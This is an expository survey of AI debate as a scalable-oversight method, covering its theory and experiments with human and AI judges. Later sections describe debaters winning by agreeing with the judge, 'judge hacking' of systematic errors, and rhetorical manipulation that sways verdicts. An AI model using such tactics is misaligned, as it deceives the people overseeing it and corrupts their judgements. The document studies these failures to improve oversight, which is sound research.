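Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare an obfuscated argument to a program written as one giant function. Such a program is probably full of bugs, but even its programmer may not know where they are. A reviewer can still say it probably doesn't work.

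Bob can respond to the 100-step argument in the same way. Suppose Alice's answer is false, exactly one step is wrong and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the answer is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one, so he gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being right. These claims are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in step 4. She then picks a step and says that 99 per cent is too low. She gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is right and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is wrong. Her average gain is therefore zero, even though Bob never found the error.

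Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two general results, using d for the number of levels and ρ for a measure of how fragile Alice's argument is:

- **Completeness:** if Alice answers honestly, knows the right answer to every subclaim and has a sufficiently stable argument, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to (share of correct answers)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. The error η can be made as small as Bob likes if he does more computation.

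If Alice answers half the questions wrong, she can therefore expect only about half the reward that an honest Alice would get. Soundness holds even if her argument is fragile and full of subclaims that neither debater can settle.

For this to be useful, Bob's computation must be comparable to Alice's, but the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The 100 steps would therefore have to be divided over several rounds, with only a few subclaims in each.

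Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. If she knew where the false step was and he didn't, she could always pick another step and collect 0.01 without risk. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post suggested that only Alice might know where the flaw is, Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge, such as copies of one model.

### The stability condition

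The tactic that protects Bob from a false argument also works against a true one. Suppose all 100 steps are right and Alice knows it. Bob again says that the answer is false and that one step is wrong, and he gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being right. The judge confirms whichever step Alice picks, but she gains only 0.01 because Bob had already rated that step at 99 per cent.

To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. Start with the correct answers to all the subclaims, then suppose that each one changes with probability at most ε. The changes may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

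probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A chain of 100 necessary steps meets this condition only if ρ is at least 100. If one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such fragile arguments with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, at least a sixth of all the studies would have to be flawed, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If each study had a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the conclusion would be wrong at most 20 per cent of the time, even if the flaws occurred in the worst possible combination.

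The designers have to choose ρ in advance because it also sets the rewards, which grow by a factor of ρ at each level. Suppose Alice divides her claim only once. With ρ set to 4, she earns 1/16, or 0.0625, if Bob admits that her answer is right. He can reduce this to 0.01 by falsely insisting that one of her 100 steps is wrong. With ρ set to 100, Bob no longer gains by lying, but Alice's reward for a correct answer is only 0.0001. A difference that small would take a very large number of debates to detect.

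Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, an honest Alice may get too little reward, but a dishonest Alice still cannot gain. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes says she does not think the protocol solves her original examples. The difficulty, she says, was always to accept long honest arguments without also accepting the dishonest ones that look like them, and a judge could already be safe by ignoring both. She adds that the honest side in the physics debates may have used the wrong tactics, and might have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

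In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with this protocol on questions about long stories. Their provers and estimators were small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models judged the final subclaims. Training had little effect. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and the provers' rewards were mostly near or below zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support.

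Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory. They describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among its likely causes. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it did not test obfuscated arguments. The result mainly shows that a theoretical equilibrium may be hard to reach in training.

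### Catching errors by random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too fragile, meaning its ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the last level, a person judges whether Alice's answer is right.

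*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* illustrates this with an AI system that has carried out a social-science project and has to defend a modelling assumption. The debaters agree that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that two-thirds do, but the true share is less than half, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be incorrect or not support the assumption, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, one bad paper could reverse the result, so Bob can object that her argument is too fragile.

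The same calculation gives these values for other arguments:

| Alice's argument | ρ | Minimum chance that one check finds an error if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all necessary | 100 | 1% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 2% |
| 55 of 99 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 66 of 99 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 90 of 99 | 2.2 | 46% |

One of the new protocol's two main improvements on prover-estimator debate is that its soundness guarantee holds for every question. Prover-estimator debate guarantees soundness only on average over many questions, so Alice could still profit from a false answer to some of them. In the new protocol, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing a false answer to any question.

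The new protocol also has a stronger equilibrium, because honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters: it is best whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob finds the best reply to it. His reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways, so he may need several rounds of training for each of hers.

With three levels and ρ equal to 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, and about 190 repetitions give a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box it can only query. This supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that judges can trust only short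 or robust arguments.

Bob does not need to know which of Alice's subclaims are false or explain what is wrong with them. When the argument for a false conclusion is robust, it needs many false subclaims, so a random check is likely to find one. The protocol therefore favours the truth for a different reason from the original proposal, which relied on a lie being harder to defend than to refute.

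The proof assumes the final human judgement is always correct, so occasional random mistakes could undermine it. If judges were wrong about 2 per cent of final subclaims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 98 per cent of the time, so a single loss would not show that she had lied. The judges could instead look at how often she loses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only slightly more often than an honest one.

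### Is the evidence for a policy or a plan stable?

Neither paper tests stability on questions such as whether a past policy worked or whether a research plan is promising. The following examples are inferences from the definition.

Suppose a town banned coal fires, deaths from lung disease fell, and the debaters disagree about whether the ban caused the fall. Alice could argue in six steps: people obeyed the ban, they switched to cleaner fuel, the air improved, the weather did not cause the improvement, cleaner air saves lives, and doctors did not change how they recorded deaths. All six are necessary, so ρ is 6. If each step had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the argument could have up to a 30 per cent chance of failing. If each step needed six steps to support it, the argument would have 36 necessary parts.

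Alice could instead collect separate signs that the ban worked. For example, deaths may have fallen most in the streets with the most coal fires, mainly in winter, and less in nearby towns without a ban. If 11 of 15 equally important signs support her answer, four of those 11 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 2.75. If only eight support it, one error is enough and ρ is 8. This kind of evidence can therefore be stable or unstable, depending on how clearly it favours one side.

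*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* says it is natural to distrust an argument that relies on vague human judgements and also depends on every detail. But many questions people want help with are close, and a correct answer to a close question may have no stable argument. A less precise answer can sometimes solve this. If 50 of 99 papers support an assumption, the claim "Most papers support the assumption" has a ρ of 50. The claim "Between 40 and 59 of the 99 papers support it" has a ρ of about 9, because at least ten papers would have to change to make it false. The debate could then establish that the literature is divided, but not which side is ahead.

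All these calculations apply only if the debaters agree in advance on how to combine the subclaims. A majority vote may suit 99 similar papers, but the signs in the coal example are unlikely to be equally important. The debaters may also disagree about how much weight each sign deserves, as they did about the considerations in the example of closing the main street.

Research plans raise a further difficulty because a plan's success may depend on several necessary conditions, such as whether the data exist and whether the method can detect the effect, but an experienced researcher may also judge it promising because it resembles projects that went well. Jacob Pfau, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, gives the example of deciding which experiment to run next. He suggests testing this "research taste" by asking whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another, where the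 debaters can see the proof and the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the judge would have to decide which proof is more natural. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

### Many weak considerations that share a weakness

Considerations about history or research are often correlated because they share data, methods or assumptions. Correlation alone does not make an argument unstable, since the definition already allows for the worst combination of errors. If all 15 signs in the coal example relied on the same register of deaths, Alice could make the register's accuracy a separate subclaim. The whole argument would depend on that subclaim, but ρ would rise only from 2.75 to 3.75.

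This works only if somebody notices the shared source. If nobody does, the debaters may agree on a rule under which 11 accurate observations prove that the ban worked, when they prove only that doctors recorded deaths differently. Random checks would not reveal the mistake, because each observation would match the register.

Correlated errors matter more when Alice adds evidence to make a fragile argument stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supporting each step with many independent pieces of evidence and following the majority. Suppose a chain has 100 necessary steps, and each piece of evidence is wrong 5 per cent of the time. With one piece per step and independent errors, the whole chain is right less than 1 per cent of the time. With nine independent pieces per step, the majority is wrong about once in 30,000 steps, and the chain is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

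If the nine pieces share a blind spot, they may all be wrong together 5 per cent of the time, and their majority is then no more reliable than a single piece. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post whose author says that no specialist has checked it, works out how this limits the value of more evidence. The effective number of independent pieces among n is

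n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

where c is the correlation between any two errors. With a correlation of only 0.01, even a million pieces are worth no more than 100 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth no more than ten. Checking each piece separately would not reveal the problem, because each is wrong no more often than an independent piece would be.

The independence of the evidence matters for safety as well as usefulness, because a dishonest Alice could present many versions of the same weak evidence as separate support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check for independence, which has to be established some other way. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could accurately say if even three pieces of evidence are independent.

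## Contested factual claims and judges with prior beliefs

Prover-estimator debate ends with a person judging one small claim, and the proofs assume that the person judges it correctly. But people often have an opinion before the debate starts. A judge who is sure that masks don't work may understand good evidence that they do and still rule that they don't.

### Disputed, unfamiliar and unsettled claims

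A claim can be hard to judge for several reasons:

- A **contested factual claim** has a true answer, but people hold strong opposing beliefs about it. One example is whether home-made cloth masks block a virus less well than surgical masks.
- An **unfamiliar claim** has a known answer that most people have never had reason to think about, such as whether chemists have made mirror-image versions of biological molecules.
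- An **unsettled claim** is one that experts cannot yet answer, such as whether a new drug will pass its final trial.

A claim can change category. In early 2020, nobody knew whether hydroxychloroquine helped patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Large trials then found that it didn't, but many people continued to believe that it did.

A debate about an unfamiliar claim can give the judge information she lacks, but when the claim is contested, she may also have to give up a belief. Suppose a debate produces evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A judge who first gave the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true should raise that to 80 per cent. One who first gave it 10 per cent should raise that to only 31 per cent, so she still rules that the claim is false, even though she weighed the evidence correctly.

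She may also have confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. If she gave the evidence only half its proper weight in the odds, she would end at 18 per cent. A debater rewarded for winning loses in both cases.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They selected claims on which people's existing beliefs might affect their first judgement. They recruited 68 judges from a survey of 650 people in the United States. Half the judges had mainstream beliefs, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work.

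GPT-4o played both debaters, or the single consultant. Each session had three rounds, and the judge could question the models. The models could quote from a collection of web pages that the judge could not open, some reliable and some spreading misinformation. A debater could therefore quote a misleading website accurately, and the judge had to decide whether to believe it. In the experiments with hidden stories, every verified quotation came from the text that determined the right answer.

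The judges gave a verdict before and after each session. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 sessions of each type. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper emphasises the margin by which debate beat consultancy, which was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones. These margins differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

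The 4.7-point margin may also be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues report p = 0.2 for it in their text, which is not statistically significant, but p < 0.01 in a chart caption. The p-value in the text is more credible, because a gap this small could easily arise by chance with 216 debates and 221 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues also found no reliable difference between the two groups in how much debate improved on consultancy, after accounting for each person judging several claims (p = 0.13).

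The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, which is surprising if the sceptics' beliefs were influencing their answers. Many of the claims concern details, such as whether men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. Someone with strong opinions about the pandemic may have no opinion on such details. The experiment may therefore have tested judges partly on unfamiliar claims about a contested topic.

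The judges' initial confidence measures the strength of their beliefs more directly. After a debate, 61.5 per cent of judges who began with a wrong answer and less than 40 per cent confidence changed to the right answer, compared with only 33.3 per cent of those who began at least 70 per cent confident in a wrong answer. Consultancy corrected 41.9 per cent of judges this confident, but the difference from debate was not significant.

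Debate did make the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared penalty from the frost example, so lower is better. A judge who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

Debate's ten-point margin over consultancy may be partly due to differences between the judges. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited back only 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected. The seven-point gain from debate is less exposed to this problem because it compares the same judges before and after.

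### Debates about little-known discoveries

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests debate on unfamiliar claims. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements on each of ten scientific and technological topics, including mirror-image molecules, supersonic aircraft and lab-grown embryo models. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research into such flights and then concluded they were not viable.

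The five experiments had 507 participants. They first chose between two general beliefs, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they do not, so that the researchers could recruit similar numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs. They then chose one of the two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again. Each person judged only one session.

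Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the same claim again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, perhaps because the researchers had made the false statements plausible. Its final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing in a group of 92. The direction in which people changed their minds is stronger evidence for debate. After a debate, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 moved the other way. After consultancy, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

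People whose general belief was wrong improved most, from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, while those whose general belief was right went from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own after correction. The researchers also acknowledge that no experts in these fields verified the statements.

Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after it, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the benefit carries over to related claims. But the result does not differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0 after correction). The researchers also note that people did about equally well whether they judged the debated claim or a related one. That comparison is too imprecise to support their interpretation, since the true difference could be anywhere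 from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

### Protecting right beliefs and correcting wrong ones

The table shows how often judges in both studies changed their minds in each direction, as percentages calculated from the published figures.

| Change of mind | COVID-19, debate | COVID-19, consultancy | Little-known topics, debate | Little-known topics, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
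| Wrong at first, right afterwards | 45 | 46 | 35 | 41 |
| Right at first, wrong afterwards | 15 | 31 | 11 | 44 |

Debate did not correct wrong beliefs more often than consultancy did. It did better because fewer judges abandoned a right answer.

The likely reason is that one debater always defends the true answer, while a consultant defends it only half the time. In the COVID-19 study, consultants who argued for a false answer talked judges out of the true one in 51 per cent of sessions. When the consultant supported the judge's true answer, only 10 per cent of judges abandoned it. Rahman and colleagues say that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them, but judges changed their answer in about 60 per cent of those sessions.

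Neither study included double consultancy, so the results cannot show whether letting the debaters refute each other helped. On the hidden stories, most of the benefit of debate had come from hearing both cases.

The same figures suggest that a debater who only wanted to win, and who knew the judge's first answer and could choose its side, should agree with the judge. The researchers in both studies assigned the debaters' answers and did not train the debaters on the verdicts. Judges kept their first answer in 74 per cent of the COVID-19 debates, so a debater who always agreed with the judge would have won that share. One who always argued for the truth would have won 70 per cent. On the little-known topics, the figures are 75 and 58 per cent.

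The true answer still had an advantage in the COVID-19 debates. An answer that the judge already believed won 85 per cent of the time if it was true and 55 per cent if it was false, so the true answer lost more often than it won when the judge started with a false belief. The debate was therefore not incentive-compatible, because a debater could do better by agreeing with the judge. The economists in the minimum-wage example had the same incentive.

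This calculation assumes that judges would rule the same way if the debaters chose their own sides. A debater in training might not know what a particular judge believes, although it could learn what most judges believe. As a remedy, developers could use equal numbers of judges with each belief and not tell the debaters which kind they will face. If the rates in the table held, the true answer would then win about 65 per cent of the COVID-19 debates and 62 per cent of the others, and debaters could no longer adopt a strategy of agreeing with the judge. For a real question, though, developers would have to find people who disagree about it, and on some questions nearly everybody starts out wrong.

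### Knowing which answer the AI prefers

Judges may also have beliefs about the AI system itself. Someone who thinks a model is usually right may defer to it even when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* reports an experiment on this with 192 people. Each person answered four questions, one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

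Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This resembles double consultancy, except that participants could then find out which answer the model preferred. The researchers hoped that considering both sides would reduce confirmation bias.

Participants' final answers were right 71 per cent of the time and the model's were right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have done better to copy the model. Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it did make people less deferential to the model. On average, participants who had read both arguments multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about three after talking to it, compared with about five for the others.

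In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Across both groups, only 72 of the 192 participants answered such a question correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants found contradictions in the model's replies, pieced together the answer from several of them, or did both.

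Letting people look things up may not solve the problem. In a second experiment, participants searched online to check a model's long answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

A debate can avoid some of this deference if the judge does not know which side the model would choose. *Confirmation bias* describes a judge with no prior belief and no knowledge of the model's preference as the ideal case, but says this is unlikely to be common in practice. For example, developers checking whether a system is safe may ask judges who already assume it is competent.

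### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge and asked it to judge as that person. These imitation judges were right in 77 to 79 per cent of debates, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges and 69.8 per cent for GPT-4o without a persona. Rahman and colleagues see this as a promising way to supervise advanced models.

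However, the personas did not make GPT-4o better at predicting people's verdicts in debates. It agreed with the human judges 66.1 per cent of the time with a persona and 67.9 per cent without one. Given how accurate the human and imitation judges were, they would agree about 61 per cent of the time even if their errors were unrelated. The imitation judges therefore reproduced few of the mistakes that prior beliefs cause in people. GPT-4o was also the debater, so the judge was not weaker than the systems it supervised.

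Rahman and colleagues also tested two AI judges, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, on about 180 claims about climate change. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, which was steadier with debate. In debates, GPT-4o's accuracy depended partly on whether the debater defending the true answer spoke first. About four-fifths of the claims were true, so a judge could score about 80 per cent by accepting all of them. No people judged these claims, so the results are limited evidence of how debate affects people's beliefs about the climate.

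*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports mixed results for AI judges. The researchers tested each model without an assigned belief, then told it to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
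|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 89.9 → 95.0 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, but the change narrowly missed significance. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did worse after hearing both sides, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a judge that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

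Smaller models did worse. When Gemma-3-4B was assigned no belief, its accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent after debate. The order of the arguments affected its judgments more than which one was true. It was right 67.7 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3 per cent when it came second.

The researchers suggest that debate helps more when it gives the judge missing information than when the judge has to revise a belief. The AI judges probably knew most of the answers from their training, so a debate had little to add. Claude Sonnet 4 may also have been too close in ability to the debaters, while the smallest models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Elasky and colleagues had found a similar limit with code and puzzles.

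### Panels of judges

A panel might cancel out its members' individual errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this with 72 groups of three people who had each read the same debate separately and never met as a group. The accuracy of the groups' majority verdicts rose from 43.1 per cent before the debates to 62.5 per cent after them. With each vote weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the highest final accuracy of any method tried with people.

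Part of this larger gain is arithmetic. If three people vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right more often than a single judge when p is above one half, and less often when p is below it. In the main debate experiment, individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a gain of 16 points. The accuracy of majorities of three such judges would rise from about 37 to 61 per cent, a gain of 24 points, even though no judge would have learned more from the debate.

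For the same reason, voting cannot reliably correct a belief that most of the panel shares. After the debate, the confidence-weighted vote was right only 44.4 per cent of the time in groups where most people had started with the wrong general belief, compared with 86.1 per cent in groups where most had started with the right one. Panels with a mix of beliefs might avoid shared errors, which is part of the theoretical case for using juries in debate.

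Group discussion did not further improve people's accuracy. In a separate experiment, small groups talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority often gave in to the majority, and did so more often when they were right. In panels of three, 25.8 per cent of correct minority judges switched to the wrong answer, while 17.7 per cent of mistaken ones switched to the right answer. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent. Panels that had to reach agreement did worse, with accuracy falling from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during the discussion.

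The researchers suggest that this could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the evidence for that is weak. In panels of three copies of one model, the difference between how often correct and mistaken minorities gave way was not statistically significant. In panels that combined different models and personas, the pattern reversed, and mistaken judges gave way more often. The panel members were also judges exchanging opinions, not debaters trying to win. The results are better evidence that copies of one model tend to follow the majority, which would make them a poor substitute for a panel of independent judges.

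### Claims whose answers arrive later

Both studies of prior beliefs needed a reference answer to score the judges. Rahman and colleagues excluded vague claims and claims whose truth might change over time. The researchers who used little-known topics also required an identifiable right answer, but they point out that the subjects on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as divisive political questions, often have no agreed answer to score judges against. Experimenters therefore tend to choose between studying strong beliefs and scoring judges reliably.

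Forecasts offer a way to test debate on unsettled claims. Two debaters could argue about whether a drug will pass its final trial, and the experimenters could record the judge's probability before and after the debate. Nobody would know the answer yet, so the debaters could not have learned it in training and the experimenters could not deliberately assign one debater to defend it. When the trial ended, the experimenters could score both probabilities to see whether the debate had made the judge's forecast more accurate.

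Such a test would need many forecasts, because even a good judge will get some wrong by chance. An event that is 70 per cent likely still fails to happen three times in ten. Suppose debate raised the share of correct yes-or-no forecasts from 63 to 70 per cent, about the gain that Rahman and colleagues found. An experiment would need roughly 700 forecasts made with debate and a separate 700 made without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

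Other sources of advice can also improve forecasts, so experimenters would need to compare debate with them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which AI models became 17 to 28 per cent more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, with no argument for it. If a judge did just as well with that forecast as with a debate, the debaters' arguments would have added nothing.

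Forecasts would also leave out many of the unsettled questions that people care about. For example, no later event will show how many deaths a past lockdown prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Debaters could argue about related predictions, such as what researchers will find in unexamined records. But the judge would still have to decide how much those findings reveal about the lockdown, and her existing beliefs could influence that decision too.

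## Persuasive skill that does not depend on truth

A debater can win without having the better answer by agreeing with the judge, but it has to know or guess what she believes. Other techniques, such as sounding certain or expert, may work on almost any judge and for almost any answer.

One objection to debate as a training method is that training on the verdicts rewards techniques that raise a debater's chance of winning by the same amount whether its answer is true or false. The verdict shows which debater won but not why, so the training process cannot tell whether it is rewarding a good answer or a good performance.

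### How much a technique is worth

Suppose that, other things equal, having the true answer multiplies a debater's odds of winning by 1.5, and using some technique multiplies them by 2. The table shows the percentage of debates that the true answer wins.

| | False side argues plainly | False side uses the technique |
|---|---|---|
| True side argues plainly | 60 | 43 |
| True side uses the technique | 75 | 60 |

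Each side does better with the technique whatever the other does, so both will learn it. When neither uses it, the debater defending the false answer wins 40 per cent of the time. Switching to the true answer would raise that to 50 per cent, because both debaters would then be giving the same answer. Keeping the false answer and learning the technique would raise it to 57 per cent, so training at this stage rewards learning the technique more than switching to the true answer.

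Once both debaters use the technique, its effects cancel and the true answer wins 60 per cent of the time again, so a technique that helps both answers equally doesn't make lying the winning strategy on its own. But debates have length limits, and words used for performance leave less room for evidence. If debaters left out enough evidence to reduce the value of the truth from 1.5 to 1.1, the true answer would win only 52 per cent of the time.

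The technique may also help false answers more than true ones, perhaps because a debater can make an invented explanation as tidy as necessary. If the technique doubled the odds for a false answer but multiplied them by only 1.2 for a true one, the true answer would win 47 per cent of the time when both sides used it, so debaters would do best by defending false answers.

### Errors that average out and errors that debaters can learn

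Judges make mistakes even when nobody manipulates them, and some of these mistakes are harmless to training. Suppose a judge reverses her verdict at random with probability q, for example because she misreads the names. A debater who would have won with probability p now wins with probability

q + (1 − 2q)p

As long as q is below one half, a higher p still means a higher chance of winning, so the best strategy stays the same. With q at 20 per cent, differences between strategies shrink to 60 per cent of their former size, so training would need almost three times as many debates to detect them.

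A systematic error depends on something that the debaters can control. For example, a judge might side with the wrong debater whenever its speech contains an exact-looking percentage. If this happens in one debate out of a hundred, she will be wrong 1 per cent of the time in a test before training. Training then rewards speeches with exact-looking percentages, and soon most speeches contain them. More debates do not help, because she makes the same mistake every time. Exploiting such an error to win is called judge hacking. The critics in the mathematics experiments did this when they won with longer and longer objections.

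*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving's 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute, also distinguishes random noise in people's answers from systematic error. Asking enough people removes the noise. If people are systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

### Manipulated debates about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical manipulation can change people's verdicts in a debate. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI model accused the true culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious.

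Each debater gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. Debaters could interpret the evidence differently but not invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, leaving the facts of the case unchanged. One manipulation repeatedly returned to the facts presented first so that they framed everything that followed. The others made the argument longer, added specialist language or relied on faulty reasoning. The researchers applied each manipulation to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, producing 64 manipulated debates in addition to four plain ones.

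The 369 judges each read one debate without seeing the story and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit. The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The published counts imply that the manipulated side won 58.6 per cent of the manipulated debates, 8.6 points above an even chance. The side with the true answer won 51.5 per cent of all debates, an advantage of only 1.5 points, and with 369 judges that advantage could be anywhere from about −4 to +7 points. The manipulated side won about 60 per cent of the time when it accused the culprit and about 57 per cent when it accused the innocent suspect, which is close to what the objection describes.

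However, the small truth advantage may be due more to the choice of these four stories than to debate itself. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72 per cent on the easiest story to 29 per cent on the hardest, so four other stories could have produced a very different average.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but that side spoke first in the same two stories every time. Judges also found those two stories easier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from that of difficulty.

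In a story about a stolen necklace, marks on a carpet pointed to the culprit, while an innocent colonel had a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with only 4 of the other 16. In the two hardest stories, judges hardly ever cited physical evidence. This fits the earlier experiments, in which the truth did best when a debater could point to something close to a decisive statement. But judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the manipulated debater 69 per cent of the time, so relying on it did not protect them from the manipulation.

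The 8.6 points come from selected manipulations, and an average attempt might have less effect. The researchers tried each manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed it the other way. They rewrote the debates that failed. This selection makes the experiment more like training, which also keeps whatever wins verdicts. Developers plan to use AI models to predict human verdicts, and in this experiment techniques that swayed AI judges also swayed people.

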